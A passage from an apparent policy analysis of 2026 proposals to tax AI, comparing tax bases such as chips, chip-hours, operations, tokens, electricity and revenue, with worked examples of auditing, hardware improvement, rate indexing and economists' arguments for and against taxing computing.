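| H.R. 10044 (Rep. Greg Casar) | Market value of tokens, or AI revenue | 2% or 3%, rising with unemployment | Large AI companies | Introduced 6 August |
| H.R. 10102 (Rep. Andrea Salinas) | Electricity | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Data centres above 1 megawatt | Introduced 13 August |
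| Make AI Work for Americans Act (Sen. Mark Kelly) | Data that AI generates, advertising revenue and excess profits | A price per unit of data for the AI part | The largest technology companies | Introduced 24 September |
| White paper (Sen. Ron Wyden) | Receipts of data centres | A "low single-digit rate" | Data-centre operators | Published 6 August |
| Tom Steyer's campaign for governor of California | Tokens | A "fraction of a cent" | Large corporate users | Campaign proposal |

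None of these is law. The three bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI products and automation, along with general reforms such as a higher corporate income tax. The list includes taxes on electricity, revenue and tokens, but none on computing operations.

For a tax office, the practical difference between the bases is who holds the records:

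| Base | Who holds the record | How officials could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | The owner, the manufacturer and customs | Compare the owner's declaration with sales and import records |
| Chip-hours | The cloud company, or the owner if it uses its own chips | Compare the cloud company's records with its customers' invoices |
| Operations | The company that trains or runs the model | Recalculate the total from the model's size or from chip-hours |
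| Tokens | The company that runs the model | Compare its logs with customers' invoices |
| Electricity | The utility, or the owner if it generates its own | Read the meter |
| Revenue | The seller | Compare its accounts with its customers' |

A tax on chips owned is easy to check, because each chip has a manufacturer and usually an invoice. But the law has to choose between counting chips, rating them and using their price. A flat tax per chip would be the same for Nvidia's H20 as for its far more powerful Rubin. If the law used Total Processing Performance (TPP), the export control rating, the tax on a Rubin would be 59 times the tax on an H20. The 25% import tariff of January 2026 is instead a share of the price. Any of these taxes would be the same for an idle chip as for a busy one.

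Chip-hours come closer to actual use, and cloud companies already bill for many of them. A company that uses its own chips has no such bill, so officials would have to check its internal logs against other evidence, such as electricity use. Suppose a company with 10,000 H100s reports 40 million chip-hours in a year, out of a possible 87.6 million. At full power, each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. If the data centre's meter shows 100 million kilowatt-hours, that is enough to run the chips at full power for about 71 million chip-hours. The gap would justify an audit, but it wouldn't prove the return false, because idle chips also draw some power.

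The law would also have to define an hour of use. If a customer reserves a chip for a month but runs it for only a week, the total is 720 chip-hours if the law counts reserved time and 168 if it counts running time.

Operations are the most direct measure of computing, but they are the hardest to audit because no one bills for them and both counting methods depend on figures that many companies keep secret. Under a tax of one dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the 30% error that the European Commission accepts would amount to $3 million for a developer that reported 10²⁵ FLOP.

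Gordon and Patel include computing power among the tax bases under discussion in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, but the five proposals above don't tax it directly. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill uses training compute only to help decide which companies pay. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. The bill's definition of "AI services" refers to models trained with more than a set amount of computing.

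### Electricity

H.R. 10102, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is the simplest of the bills. It would charge each data centre 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity and divide the revenue equally among five federal funds, including those for affordable housing and highways. The bill went to three House committees in August (LegiScan, *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, 2026).

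The bill defines a data centre as a facility that primarily contains electronic equipment that processes, stores or transmits digital information, and whose maximum rated capacity or peak load exceeds 1 megawatt. The definition doesn't mention AI, so the tax would also cover a bank's servers and probably a large telephone exchange.

Techstrong IT gives the example of a 100-megawatt data centre that runs continuously:

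100,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.01 = $8.76 million a year

At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, the tax comes to 1.4 cents per chip-hour, or 0.7% of a $2 rental price.

Utilities already measure electricity and have their own reasons to do so accurately. The tax also covers power generated on site, according to Capitol Releases, but this is harder to check. A data centre with gas turbines would have to meter its own output, and officials could compare its figures with its fuel purchases.

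The meter measures electricity exactly, but electricity is the wrong thing to measure if the aim is to tax computing. The reading includes cooling, so a data centre in a hot climate could owe more than one in a cool climate for the same work. Because the tax applies to all of a data centre's electricity once it meets the size test, one that draws a constant 1.01 megawatts would owe about $88,000 a year, while one that draws 0.99 megawatts would owe nothing. The bill doesn't define a "facility", so an owner might try to split one site into several small ones. It also imposes the tax "on each data center" without naming the owner, the operator or the tenant as the taxpayer.

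Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, raising that much would require taxing 176 billion kilowatt-hours, the amount Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated all American data centres used in 2023. The forecast is therefore probably too low for 2026, even though the laboratory's figure includes some data centres below 1 megawatt.

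### Tokens or revenue

H.R. 10044 has a longer title that describes it as a tax on "artificial intelligence token usage", according to the official record of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). But a company would not owe a fixed sum per token. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* summarises the calculation, in which the company pays the higher of two amounts:

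- **Token amount:** the fair market value of the tokens processed × 2%
- **Transaction amount:** the payments for AI services, plus certain dealings with related companies × 3%

Those rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5%, and both increase as unemployment rises above that level. The bill uses the U-4 unemployment rate, which includes everyone in the usual figure plus people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none. The tax would begin a year after the bill became law, and the Treasury could suspend or adjust it in an extraordinary national emergency.

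Taxpayers under the proposed AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) would include companies that develop a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) or sell access to one. Some research and non-profit uses would be exempt (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

Because the two rates differ, the token amount is higher only when the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times the company's revenue. The table compares two invented companies whose tokens have the same market value:

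| | Company A sells most of its output | Company B gives much of it away |
|---|---|---|
| Market value of tokens | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Revenue from AI | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| Token amount (2%) | $200 million | $200 million |
| Transaction amount (3%) | $300 million | $120 million |
| Tax owed | $300 million | $200 million |

H.R. 10044 amounts to a 3% revenue tax for a company that sells its tokens at market prices. The token amount matters mainly for free products and for models a company uses itself. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested a 3% tax on model revenue.

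In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* post, Casar said the two-part design, which taxes the higher amount, would stop companies from lowering their tax by changing the definition of a token. But a tax on total market value is already fairly safe from that tactic. If a company makes its tokens twice as long and charges twice as much for each, it processes half as many, and their total value stays the same.

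The phrase "fair market value" leaves a bigger loophole. AI companies publish list prices but often give large discounts, for example to customers who can wait several hours for an answer. Suppose all of a company's customers pay half the list price. If officials value the tokens at the list price, they are worth twice the company's revenue, and the token amount is 4% of revenue. If officials use the prices customers paid, the company owes 3% of revenue. Tokens from a model that a company keeps for itself have no market price.

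Revenue is easier to verify, since the seller's accounts should match its customers', but companies often sell AI as part of another product. If an office software subscription costs $20 a month without an AI assistant and $30 with one, the AI revenue is arguably $10. When every version includes the assistant, there is no price without it to compare, and the seller has a reason to assign as little of the price to AI as it can.

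Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no seller to tax. Under the bill described in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), the company deploying such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. Officials should be able to value the tokens, because cloud companies compete to sell access to popular open-weight models and publish their prices. They would find it harder to judge whether a company met the workforce condition. If a hospital used a model to draft letters, kept all its staff and hired fewer people two years later, officials could not tell from token logs whether that counted as reducing workforce costs.

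### Can a law define a token?

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, an economist and former director of the Congressional Budget Office, objects to a token tax on the ground that nobody can define a token. Casar answers in The American Prospect that AI companies already track usage to bill their largest customers.

Token counts are definite enough that companies already use them to bill customers. But each company defines its own tokens, so the same text can produce different counts at different companies.

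Most language models use tokens made of common combinations of characters. To create the list of tokens, a program starts with single characters (or bytes), finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large collection of text, and makes that pair a new token. It repeats this until the list reaches a chosen size, often 100,000 or more. In the phrase "the theme then", the program might first join "t" and "h", which reduces the count from 14 tokens to 11, and then join "th" and "e", which reduces it to 8.

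A longer list usually means fewer tokens for the same text. The collection matters as well, because a program that sees mostly English finds few combinations from other languages. When OpenAI introduced a new list with its GPT-4o model in 2024, it published counts for the same short greeting in 20 languages:

| Language | Tokens with the old list | Tokens with the new list |
|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 |
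| Hindi | 90 | 31 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 |

Under a fixed tax per token, the total tax on the greeting with the old list would have been more than five times as high in Gujarati as in English. The new list would have cut that tax by 77% in Gujarati and 11% in English.

A legal definition would also have to specify which tokens count. Companies usually charge less for tokens that a model reads than for those it writes, and much less for text that it has recently read and stored. Many models write long passages of reasoning before they answer, which the company may bill for but not show in full. Images and sound become tokens by different methods from text. According to Leddy, H.R. 10044 defines tokens as discrete units of data, which could describe a letter, a word or a whole file. The vague definition matters less in that bill because it taxes value rather than the number of tokens.

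Holtz-Eakin's objection applies more strongly to Steyer's proposal, because the proposal would charge by the unit. Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* notes that Steyer never specified the "fraction of a cent". If the charge applied to each token, it would have to be tiny. A thousandth of a cent per token is $10 per million tokens, which would double the price of a model that costs $10 per million. A 2% tax on that model would be 0.00002 cents per token, but the same charge per token would triple the price of a small model that costs 10 cents per million.

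Steyer's campaign said the tax would apply to large-scale corporate use, not to consumers. A provider can tell business accounts from personal ones, but it can't easily detect an employee using a personal account for work.

Taxing a percentage of the token bill avoids most of these problems. Osmonbekov reports that Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, was willing to pay a 10% tax on the company's token usage. The tax on a $1 million invoice would be $100,000 no matter how the provider divides text into tokens. Holtz-Eakin's objection therefore applies to a fixed charge per token but not to a percentage of what customers pay. The records would still disappear if providers stopped billing by the token, for example by charging for each completed task.

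### Ten kilobytes as a unit of processing

A law could avoid private definitions by counting bytes, which are the same size everywhere, and Kelly's bill appears to do this. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) describes one of the bill's three taxes as a tax on AI usage based on generated data. Leahey (2026) quotes a Bloomberg Tax column that describes the bill as putting a price on "computational processing" and defining one unit as 10 kilobytes of binary data.

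If that is the definition, the unit measures data and not processing. Ten kilobytes of plain English text is about 2,500 tokens, at four bytes per token. The table shows how much computing three models do to read or write that text, at about two operations per active parameter for each token. The last column gives the tax at one dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP:

| Model | Active parameters | Data units | Operations (FLOP) | Tax on operations |
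|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.23 billion | 1 | 6.2 × 10¹² | 0.0006 cents |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 1 | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ | 0.02 cents |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 1 | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 0.2 cents |

The largest model does about 330 times as much computing as the smallest for the same amount of data, but a tax per 10 kilobytes would charge the same for all three models.

Reasoning widens the gap. If DeepSeek-V3 writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and a 2,500-token answer, it does nine times as much computing as it would for the answer alone. The tax stays at one unit if only the answer counts as generated data, but rises to nine units if the reasoning counts too.

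The number of bytes also depends on the file format. A minute of AI-generated music takes about 960 kilobytes (96 units) as an ordinary MP3 and about 10,600 kilobytes (1,058 units) in uncompressed CD quality. A company could generate the uncompressed version and deliver an MP3, so the law would have to specify which version to measure. For text, the number of bytes varies by language. In the most common text format, an English letter takes one byte and a Hindi character takes three, so 10 kilobytes holds about three times as many characters in English. "Kilobyte" can also mean either 1,000 or 1,024 bytes, although that changes the tax by only 2.4%.

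A more literal reading of the phrase makes the problem worse, because a chip processes data internally as well as delivering it. To generate one token for one user with Llama 3.1 405B, stored as 8-bit weights, the hardware must read 405 gigabytes of weights. If all of that counted as processing, one token would amount to 40.5 million units.

The bit tax failed partly because a byte has no fixed value. Kelly's unit would have the same weakness, and it would not measure what its name suggests, because the amount of computing behind a byte of AI output also varies. One practical advantage over counting operations is that an auditor can measure a file's size without knowing anything about the model that produced it.

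### Data-centre receipts

Wyden's plan, set out in the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), would tax data centre operators on a percentage of their gross receipts (total sales before costs) rather than on a physical unit. It defines a data centre much as H.R. 10102 does but excludes internet infrastructure, small corporate IT departments and small local operators that don't sell to the biggest cloud companies.

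Many large technology companies use their data centres themselves, so there is no sale to tax. For these companies, the staff propose deemed minimum receipts, estimated from costs. Officials would add part of the cost of the buildings and equipment to annual expenses such as rent, wages and electricity, plus a profit margin. The company would pay tax on this total or on its real receipts, whichever was higher.

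The white paper doesn't set the margin or the exact tax rate, so the following figures are invented. Suppose a data centre's equipment and buildings cost $600 million a year and its other expenses are $300 million. With a 20% margin, the deemed receipts are:

($600 million + $300 million) × 1.2 = $1,080 million

At a rate of 3%, the operator owes $32.4 million even if it sells nothing. If it sells $1.5 billion of computing to others, it owes $45 million.

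Officials could check most of these costs against invoices. The annual cost of equipment is less certain because it depends on how long the chips are assumed to last. Chips bought for $3 billion cost $500 million a year if spread over six years, or $1 billion a year over three. In the example, the choice of lifespan could matter more than the profit margin.

The minimum would apply to the biggest companies, and the white paper suggests, for example, operators with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets. It would also cover any data centre that sells more than half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. Smaller operators would get an exemption for equipment from before 2024, in proportion to its original cost. For example, if a data centre had $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, its tax would fall by 20%. This exemption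 can be calculated from purchase prices, without chip ratings.

The staff would tax services that data centres in space provide to American customers, but they leave open how to treat data centres in other countries. They asked for comments by the end of August and planned to publish draft legislation in the autumn.

### A model law against AI taxes

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, wants to block taxes of this kind. In *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, ALEC opposes "discriminatory" taxes on AI products and services, arguing that they distort markets and discourage innovation.

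The model law defines computing power as a computer system's capacity to process data or carry out computational tasks. It lists four ways to measure this capacity: processing speed, memory capacity, data throughput and energy consumption. Other factors can also count.

Nobody could calculate a tax from this definition, because it gives no units and no weights. For example, it can't be used to determine whether a computer that is twice as fast as another but has half the memory has more computing power. The same looseness is useful in a ban on such taxes, because a court would only have to decide whether a tax falls on computing power. The definition's long list also makes it harder for a legislature to escape the ban by taxing kilowatt-hours instead of chips.

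ALEC's approach resembles the 1998 law that protected internet access and online trade, but Congress passed that law and it bound every state. A state that adopted ALEC's text could block a charge like Steyer's, unless a later legislature repealed the ban, but it couldn't block a federal tax such as the one in H.R. 10044. The model law therefore also calls on Congress to prohibit discriminatory federal taxes on AI.

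## How a tax per unit of computing behaves as hardware improves

Lawmakers may leave a tax rate unchanged for many years, while chip makers release faster chips every year or two. Depending on the unit taxed, the tax gets heavier or lighter with each new chip.

### The same rates on two generations of chip

Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, about as many as an H100 at 16 bits and 40% utilisation. Its successor rents for $3 an hour and performs 2.5 times as many operations in that time. Including cooling, the older chip draws 1.4 kilowatts and the newer one draws 2.8.

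The table compares four taxes that each cost 14.4 cents an hour on the older chip, which is 7.2% of the rent, or 10 cents per 10¹⁸ operations.

| Tax | Newer chip, cents per hour | Share of rent | Cents per 10¹⁸ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents per 10¹⁸ operations | 36.0 | 12.0% | 10 |
| 10.3 cents per kilowatt-hour | 28.8 | 9.6% | 8 |
| 7.2% of the rent | 21.6 | 7.2% | 6 |
| 14.4 cents per chip-hour | 14.4 | 4.8% | 4 |

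The tax on operations gets heavier relative to the rent because a dollar now buys more operations, while the tax per chip-hour gets lighter because the newer chip does more work in an hour. The electricity tax is between the two. Its rate here is about ten times the one in H.R. 10102.

A company that spends $12 million a year renting the older chips owes $864,000 under any of the four taxes. A company that spends the same amount renting the newer chips owes $1.44 million under the tax on operations, but $576,000 under the tax per chip-hour.

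These taxes would have little effect on the decision to upgrade. Before tax, the newer chip does the same work for 40% less. The saving is 37% with the tax on operations and 41% with the tax per chip-hour.

The example assumes that computing gets cheaper, but prices can rise in the short run. Tunguz (2026) reports that the rental price of Nvidia's B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks of spring 2026. At 40% utilisation and 16 bits, a B200 does about 3.24 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the tax on operations would have stayed at 32.4 cents an hour. Its share of the rent would have fallen from 14% to 6.5%. The 7.2% tax would have risen from 16.6 to 35.6 cents an hour for the same computing.

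### Lower tax for the same work

A company can also reduce its tax by computing at lower precision. Suppose a job takes a million chip-hours on the older chip at 16 bits. If the chip is twice as fast at 8 bits and the company switches, the job takes 500,000 chip-hours, and the total owed under the chip-hour tax falls from $144,000 to $72,000. The electricity tax also falls by about half. The tax on operations stays at $144,000, unless the law weights operations by bit length.

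A tax per chip-hour also depends on how chips are packaged. If a manufacturer packages two of the older chips as one and the cloud company rents the package for $4, the tax on the same work halves, even though the operations, the electricity and the total rent don't change.

A tax on operations falls when a model becomes smaller or more efficient. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a model that writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens. If its developer halves the operations needed to generate those tokens, the tax also falls by half, although the website is worth as much as before. A tax per token stays the same, so they consider it a steadier measure of the economic value that AI displaces.

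Irwin and colleagues give an example that supports a fixed sum per token, but they propose a percentage of the customer's token bill. If competition forces the developer to halve its price when its costs halve, the tax per token halves too. A fixed sum would avoid this, but a company could reduce its tax by billing in longer tokens. They are not very concerned about this, because they expect the tax to encourage tokens that save energy. That is reasonable if the model itself works in longer tokens and so takes fewer steps, but not if the company changes only the unit on its invoices.

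Computing can also move abroad. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) warns that a tax on electricity or water could lead AI companies to look for the places with the lowest taxes. Training is probably the easiest work to move, because no customer is waiting for an answer. A tax on sales is harder to avoid by moving. Under the proposal by Irwin and colleagues, a company that serves customers in Greece would pay Greek tax on their tokens wherever its chips were.

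The table shows how each change by a company affects its tax when its output stays the same. The last two columns assume a tax on sales to domestic customers.

| Change | Per operation | Per chip-hour | Per kilowatt-hour | Fixed sum per token | Percentage of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | Same | Lower | Lower | Same | Same unless prices fall |
| Two chips packaged as one | Same | Lower | Same | Same | Same |
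| Smaller model | Lower | Lower | Lower | Same | Same unless prices fall |
| Longer billing tokens | Same | Same | Same | Lower | Same |
| Computing abroad | Zero | Zero | Zero | Same | Same |

A tax set as a percentage of sales is not affected by most of these changes, but it collects nothing when there is no sale. A company that runs a free model on its own chips buys no tokens, so it would avoid this tax, though it would still pay a tax on electricity. Irwin and colleagues see such untaxed use as a core problem for token taxes and suggest research on an international register of advanced GPUs and on monitoring built into the hardware.

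They also suggest that officials charge companies that under-report their tokens a "norm" rate, based on the average token use for each type of model. The averages would need frequent updates, and a company that used far more tokens than average would gain from being charged the norm. The researchers acknowledge that neither norm rates nor audits from outside the model work reliably yet, so auditors would currently need access to the company's internal records.

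### Taxing chips or taxing services

Economists care more about whether the tax falls on production or consumption than about the unit. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguish taxes on the stock of computing, such as an annual charge on each chip, from taxes on the flow of services, such as tokens people buy.

A company buys a chip only if it expects the chip to earn back its cost. An annual tax on chips makes fewer of them worth buying, so Korinek and Lockwood would avoid it as long as people remain the main consumers of what the economy produces. If AI reduces workers' share of income, Korinek and Lockwood would rely more on taxing consumption, including AI services that people buy for themselves.

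They would exempt sales between businesses, because a tax on every sale accumulates. Suppose a software company buys $100 of tokens, adds $50 of its own costs and sells the result to a consumer. With a 10% tax on each sale, it pays $10 in tax on the tokens, charges $160 and adds $16 in tax. The total tax of $26 is about 17% of the $150 pre-tax cost. If only the final sale is taxable, the tax is $15.

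A tax on operations or chip-hours is based on use over time, and the company running the chips would owe it whether the customer was a consumer or a factory. To exempt business use, officials would have to trace operations through data centres that serve both kinds of customer at once, which is much harder than applying an exemption to an invoice.

Korinek and Lockwood would tax the stock in a more distant economy, in which AI systems own most of the capital and reinvest most of what they earn. Consumption taxes would then miss much of the economy's output. In their simplest model, the best annual tax on this capital and its returns is:

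tax rate = 1 − β

Here β is the value people place on consumption next year relative to consumption this year. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4%. A version in which people are less willing to postpone consumption and AI capital earns a high return gives about 11%. Both rates are percentages of value, so applying them wouldn't require a measure of chip speed. A fixed charge per chip would be a poor substitute because it would collect less per operation with each new generation of chips.

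Gordon and Patel raise a different problem with taxing the computing used for training: the tax base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. At 10 cents per 10¹⁸ operations, the tax on a training run of 10²⁶ operations is $10 million. If a better method needs only a sixth as many operations to train the same model, the tax falls to $1.7 million. But developers have so far used much of the saving to train better models, and the largest training runs have kept growing, so the total tax base could grow even as the tax on a given level of capability falls.

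They also point out that slowing AI conflicts with raising money, since a tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves little to tax. A fixed tax on operations could shift from raising money towards slowing AI as it takes up a larger share of the rent.

### The dispute over taxing an input

In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), Albrecht argues that computing is mostly an input to other products, such as medicines and weather forecasts. The economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that, under certain conditions, governments should tax final consumption rather than inputs. Suppose a company can check its invoices with $95 of computing or $100 of other resources. A 7.2% tax raises the cost of computing to $101.84, so the company uses the other resources. The work then takes $5 more of resources than it would without the tax, and the government collects nothing. In *The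 future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood compare a tax on computing hardware to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

Albrecht also notes that the economic loss from a tax grows with the square of its rate. By that rule, when better chips raise the tax on operations from 7.2% to 12% of the rent, the loss relative to spending on computing almost triples, even though the legal tax per operation hasn't changed.

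One reply is that a tax can influence what companies invent. Korinek and Lockwood describe work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in which a tax on technologies that replace workers encourages companies to develop tools that make workers more productive. Such a tax can be worthwhile when other ways of helping displaced workers are costly, but it stops working once human labour has lost most of its economic value. The argument is stronger for a tax on particular uses than for a tax on all computing, which would charge the same for an operation that helps a nurse read a scan as for one that replaces a call-centre worker.

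Faivre and Cen also cite the argument that when a company lays off workers, other companies lose sales because those workers have less to spend. The company ignores this cost, and a tax on automation would make the company pay it. Again, a count of operations doesn't identify the layoffs.

Irwin and colleagues argue that tax systems already favour machines, because governments generally tax labour more heavily than capital. Taxing AI would reduce this advantage. Albrecht accepts that American taxes favour machines but would correct the existing rules first. Correcting them is the more precise remedy, since it would apply to all machines and wouldn't require a definition of computing, but it could be expensive if Congress did it by cutting taxes on wages.

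The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel make a broader case for taxing capital. According to TaxProf Blog, they argue that advanced AI and robots would undermine the usual view that workers need machines and are harmed when governments tax machines. Albrecht replies that this view holds until robots have completely taken over. Their disagreement is partly about timing, as Korinek and Lockwood's two kinds of economy suggest.

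In the interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Casar argues for taxing AI directly on the grounds that the revenue would grow as AI use and unemployment grew, while company profits might not depend on AI. This argument is more convincing for a tax on the amount of AI use than for a tax on its value. If the price of a given amount of AI work falls by 40%, use has to grow by 67% to keep sales, and therefore the revenue from a percentage tax, unchanged. Casar's bill taxes value, but its rates rise with unemployment, which would offset some of the revenue lost to falling prices.

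ITIF doubts that new revenue is needed. It calculates that labour's share of income, now about 57%, would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. Over the past 73 years, the share has fallen by about 0.1% a year. That history is weak evidence about a technology that may be able to do most office work, but ITIF's calculation does show that economic growth would make up for a slow decline in labour's share.

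ITIF and Albrecht both expect a tax on American computing to push investment abroad. ITIF notes that AI companies are already looking for data-centre sites in other countries, most recently favouring Brazil and Mexico. This is a strong objection to one country taxing chips, electricity or training, but a tax on domestic sales largely avoids the problem. Albrecht observes that a tax on AI services with an exemption for businesses is just a sales tax. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, favours a general shift towards taxing consumption however AI develops.

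### Revising the rate

The simplest way to keep a fixed tax up to date is for lawmakers to change it regularly, but they may not. According to Planetizen's *Georgia to Increase Gas Tax Through Conversion to Excise Tax*, Georgia's governor said in 2015 that the state's fuel tax had stayed the same since the early 1970s.

Failing to update the tax rate would matter sooner for computing. Suppose a new generation of chips arrives every two years, each with 2.5 times the speed and 1.5 times the rent of the one before. After ten years, a chip rents for $15.19 an hour, and a fixed tax per operation adds $14.06. A tax charged per chip-hour still adds 14.4 cents, which is now about a tenth of a cent per 10¹⁸ operations.

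An expiry date on a tax forces lawmakers to reconsider it. Virginia's electricity tax on data centres began in July 2026 and ends after two years. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) sets the rate at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour and includes power that data centres generate themselves.

Virginia also keeps at most $600 million a year, an amount it reaches when data centres use about 55 billion kilowatt-hours. It returns any excess, after administrative costs, to data centres in proportion to what they paid. If data centres used 80 billion kilowatt-hours, they would pay $880 million and get back up to $280 million, so the net rate would be about 0.75 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 160 billion, the net rate would be half that. Above the limit, better hardware changes each company's share of the bill, while the state still keeps $600 million.

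### Indexing it to technology

A formula can adjust the rate without a vote. In 2015 Georgia adopted a fuel tax of 26 cents per gallon and, according to the Tax Foundation, exempted fuel from the state sales tax. The Georgia Department of Revenue explains that the rate changes each year with the average fuel efficiency of newly registered vehicles, and then with consumer prices. If efficiency rises by 2% and prices by 3%, the new rate is:

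26 × 1.02 × 1.03 = 27.3 cents per gallon

The first adjustment makes up for cars that travel further on each gallon. Justia's *2024 Code of Georgia* (2024) shows that the adjustment for consumer prices was due to end in July 2025, while the efficiency adjustment had no end date.

The same method, applied to computing, would raise a tax per chip-hour as chips got faster. In the example with two chips, the rate would rise from 14.4 to 36 cents, which is what the newer chip owes under the tax on operations. If lawmakers instead indexed the tax on operations to the cost of an operation, the tax would fall from 10 to 6 cents, and the newer chip would owe the same as under the 7.2% tax on rent. So choosing an index is much the same as choosing another tax base.

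Georgia's formula uses new vehicles, although owners of old ones pay the tax too. A computing tax indexed to new chips would be harsher on owners of old hardware, because chips improve much faster than cars. The owner of the older chip would pay 36 cents an hour, or 18% of its rent.

A Georgia state audit, *Motor fuel funds*, reports that the transport department had concerns about how the revenue department calculated the adjustment for fuel efficiency. Officials would have more to disagree about with chips, because a chip's speed depends on precision, software and the task.

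### Taxing a percentage of the price

An ad valorem tax adjusts automatically because the price reflects what buyers think a faster chip is worth. But prices can also change quickly for other reasons, such as the shortage that drove up B200 rents.

Some fuel taxes limit this. The Transportation Investment Advocacy Center (2025) lists Connecticut's tax as 8.1% of the wholesale price of fuel, with a cap at $3 per gallon. If the cap applies to the taxable price, the tax can't exceed 24.3 cents per gallon. Kentucky also links its tax to the wholesale price, but limits each year's change to 10% and never collects less than 26 cents per gallon.

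With a 7.2% tax on chip rents, capping the taxable rent at $4 an hour would have held the tax on a B200 at the April price to 28.8 cents an hour, instead of 35.6 cents. A yearly limit like Kentucky's would have held it to 18.3 cents. A stricter limit makes the tax behave more like a fixed charge per chip-hour.

Companies that own their chips pay no rent, so officials would need to assign a price, which they could take from published indexes. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes indexes of hourly rental prices for the H100, A100 and B200, based on cloud companies' prices and surveys of contracts. None of them covers a TPU. SemiAnalysis may also have a conflict of interest, because it helps AI companies find chips to rent, according to its article *The Great GPU Shortage*. A government would probably want to collect its own prices if large tax bills depended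 on them.

It would also have to decide which prices to use. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that the median posted price of the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while that of the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Sarı also found that in May 2026 the largest cloud companies listed the same GPU at three to six times the lowest price from smaller specialists. A company that used its own chips for a million hours would owe a 7.2% tax of $144,000 at a price of $2 an hour and $864,000 at six times that price.
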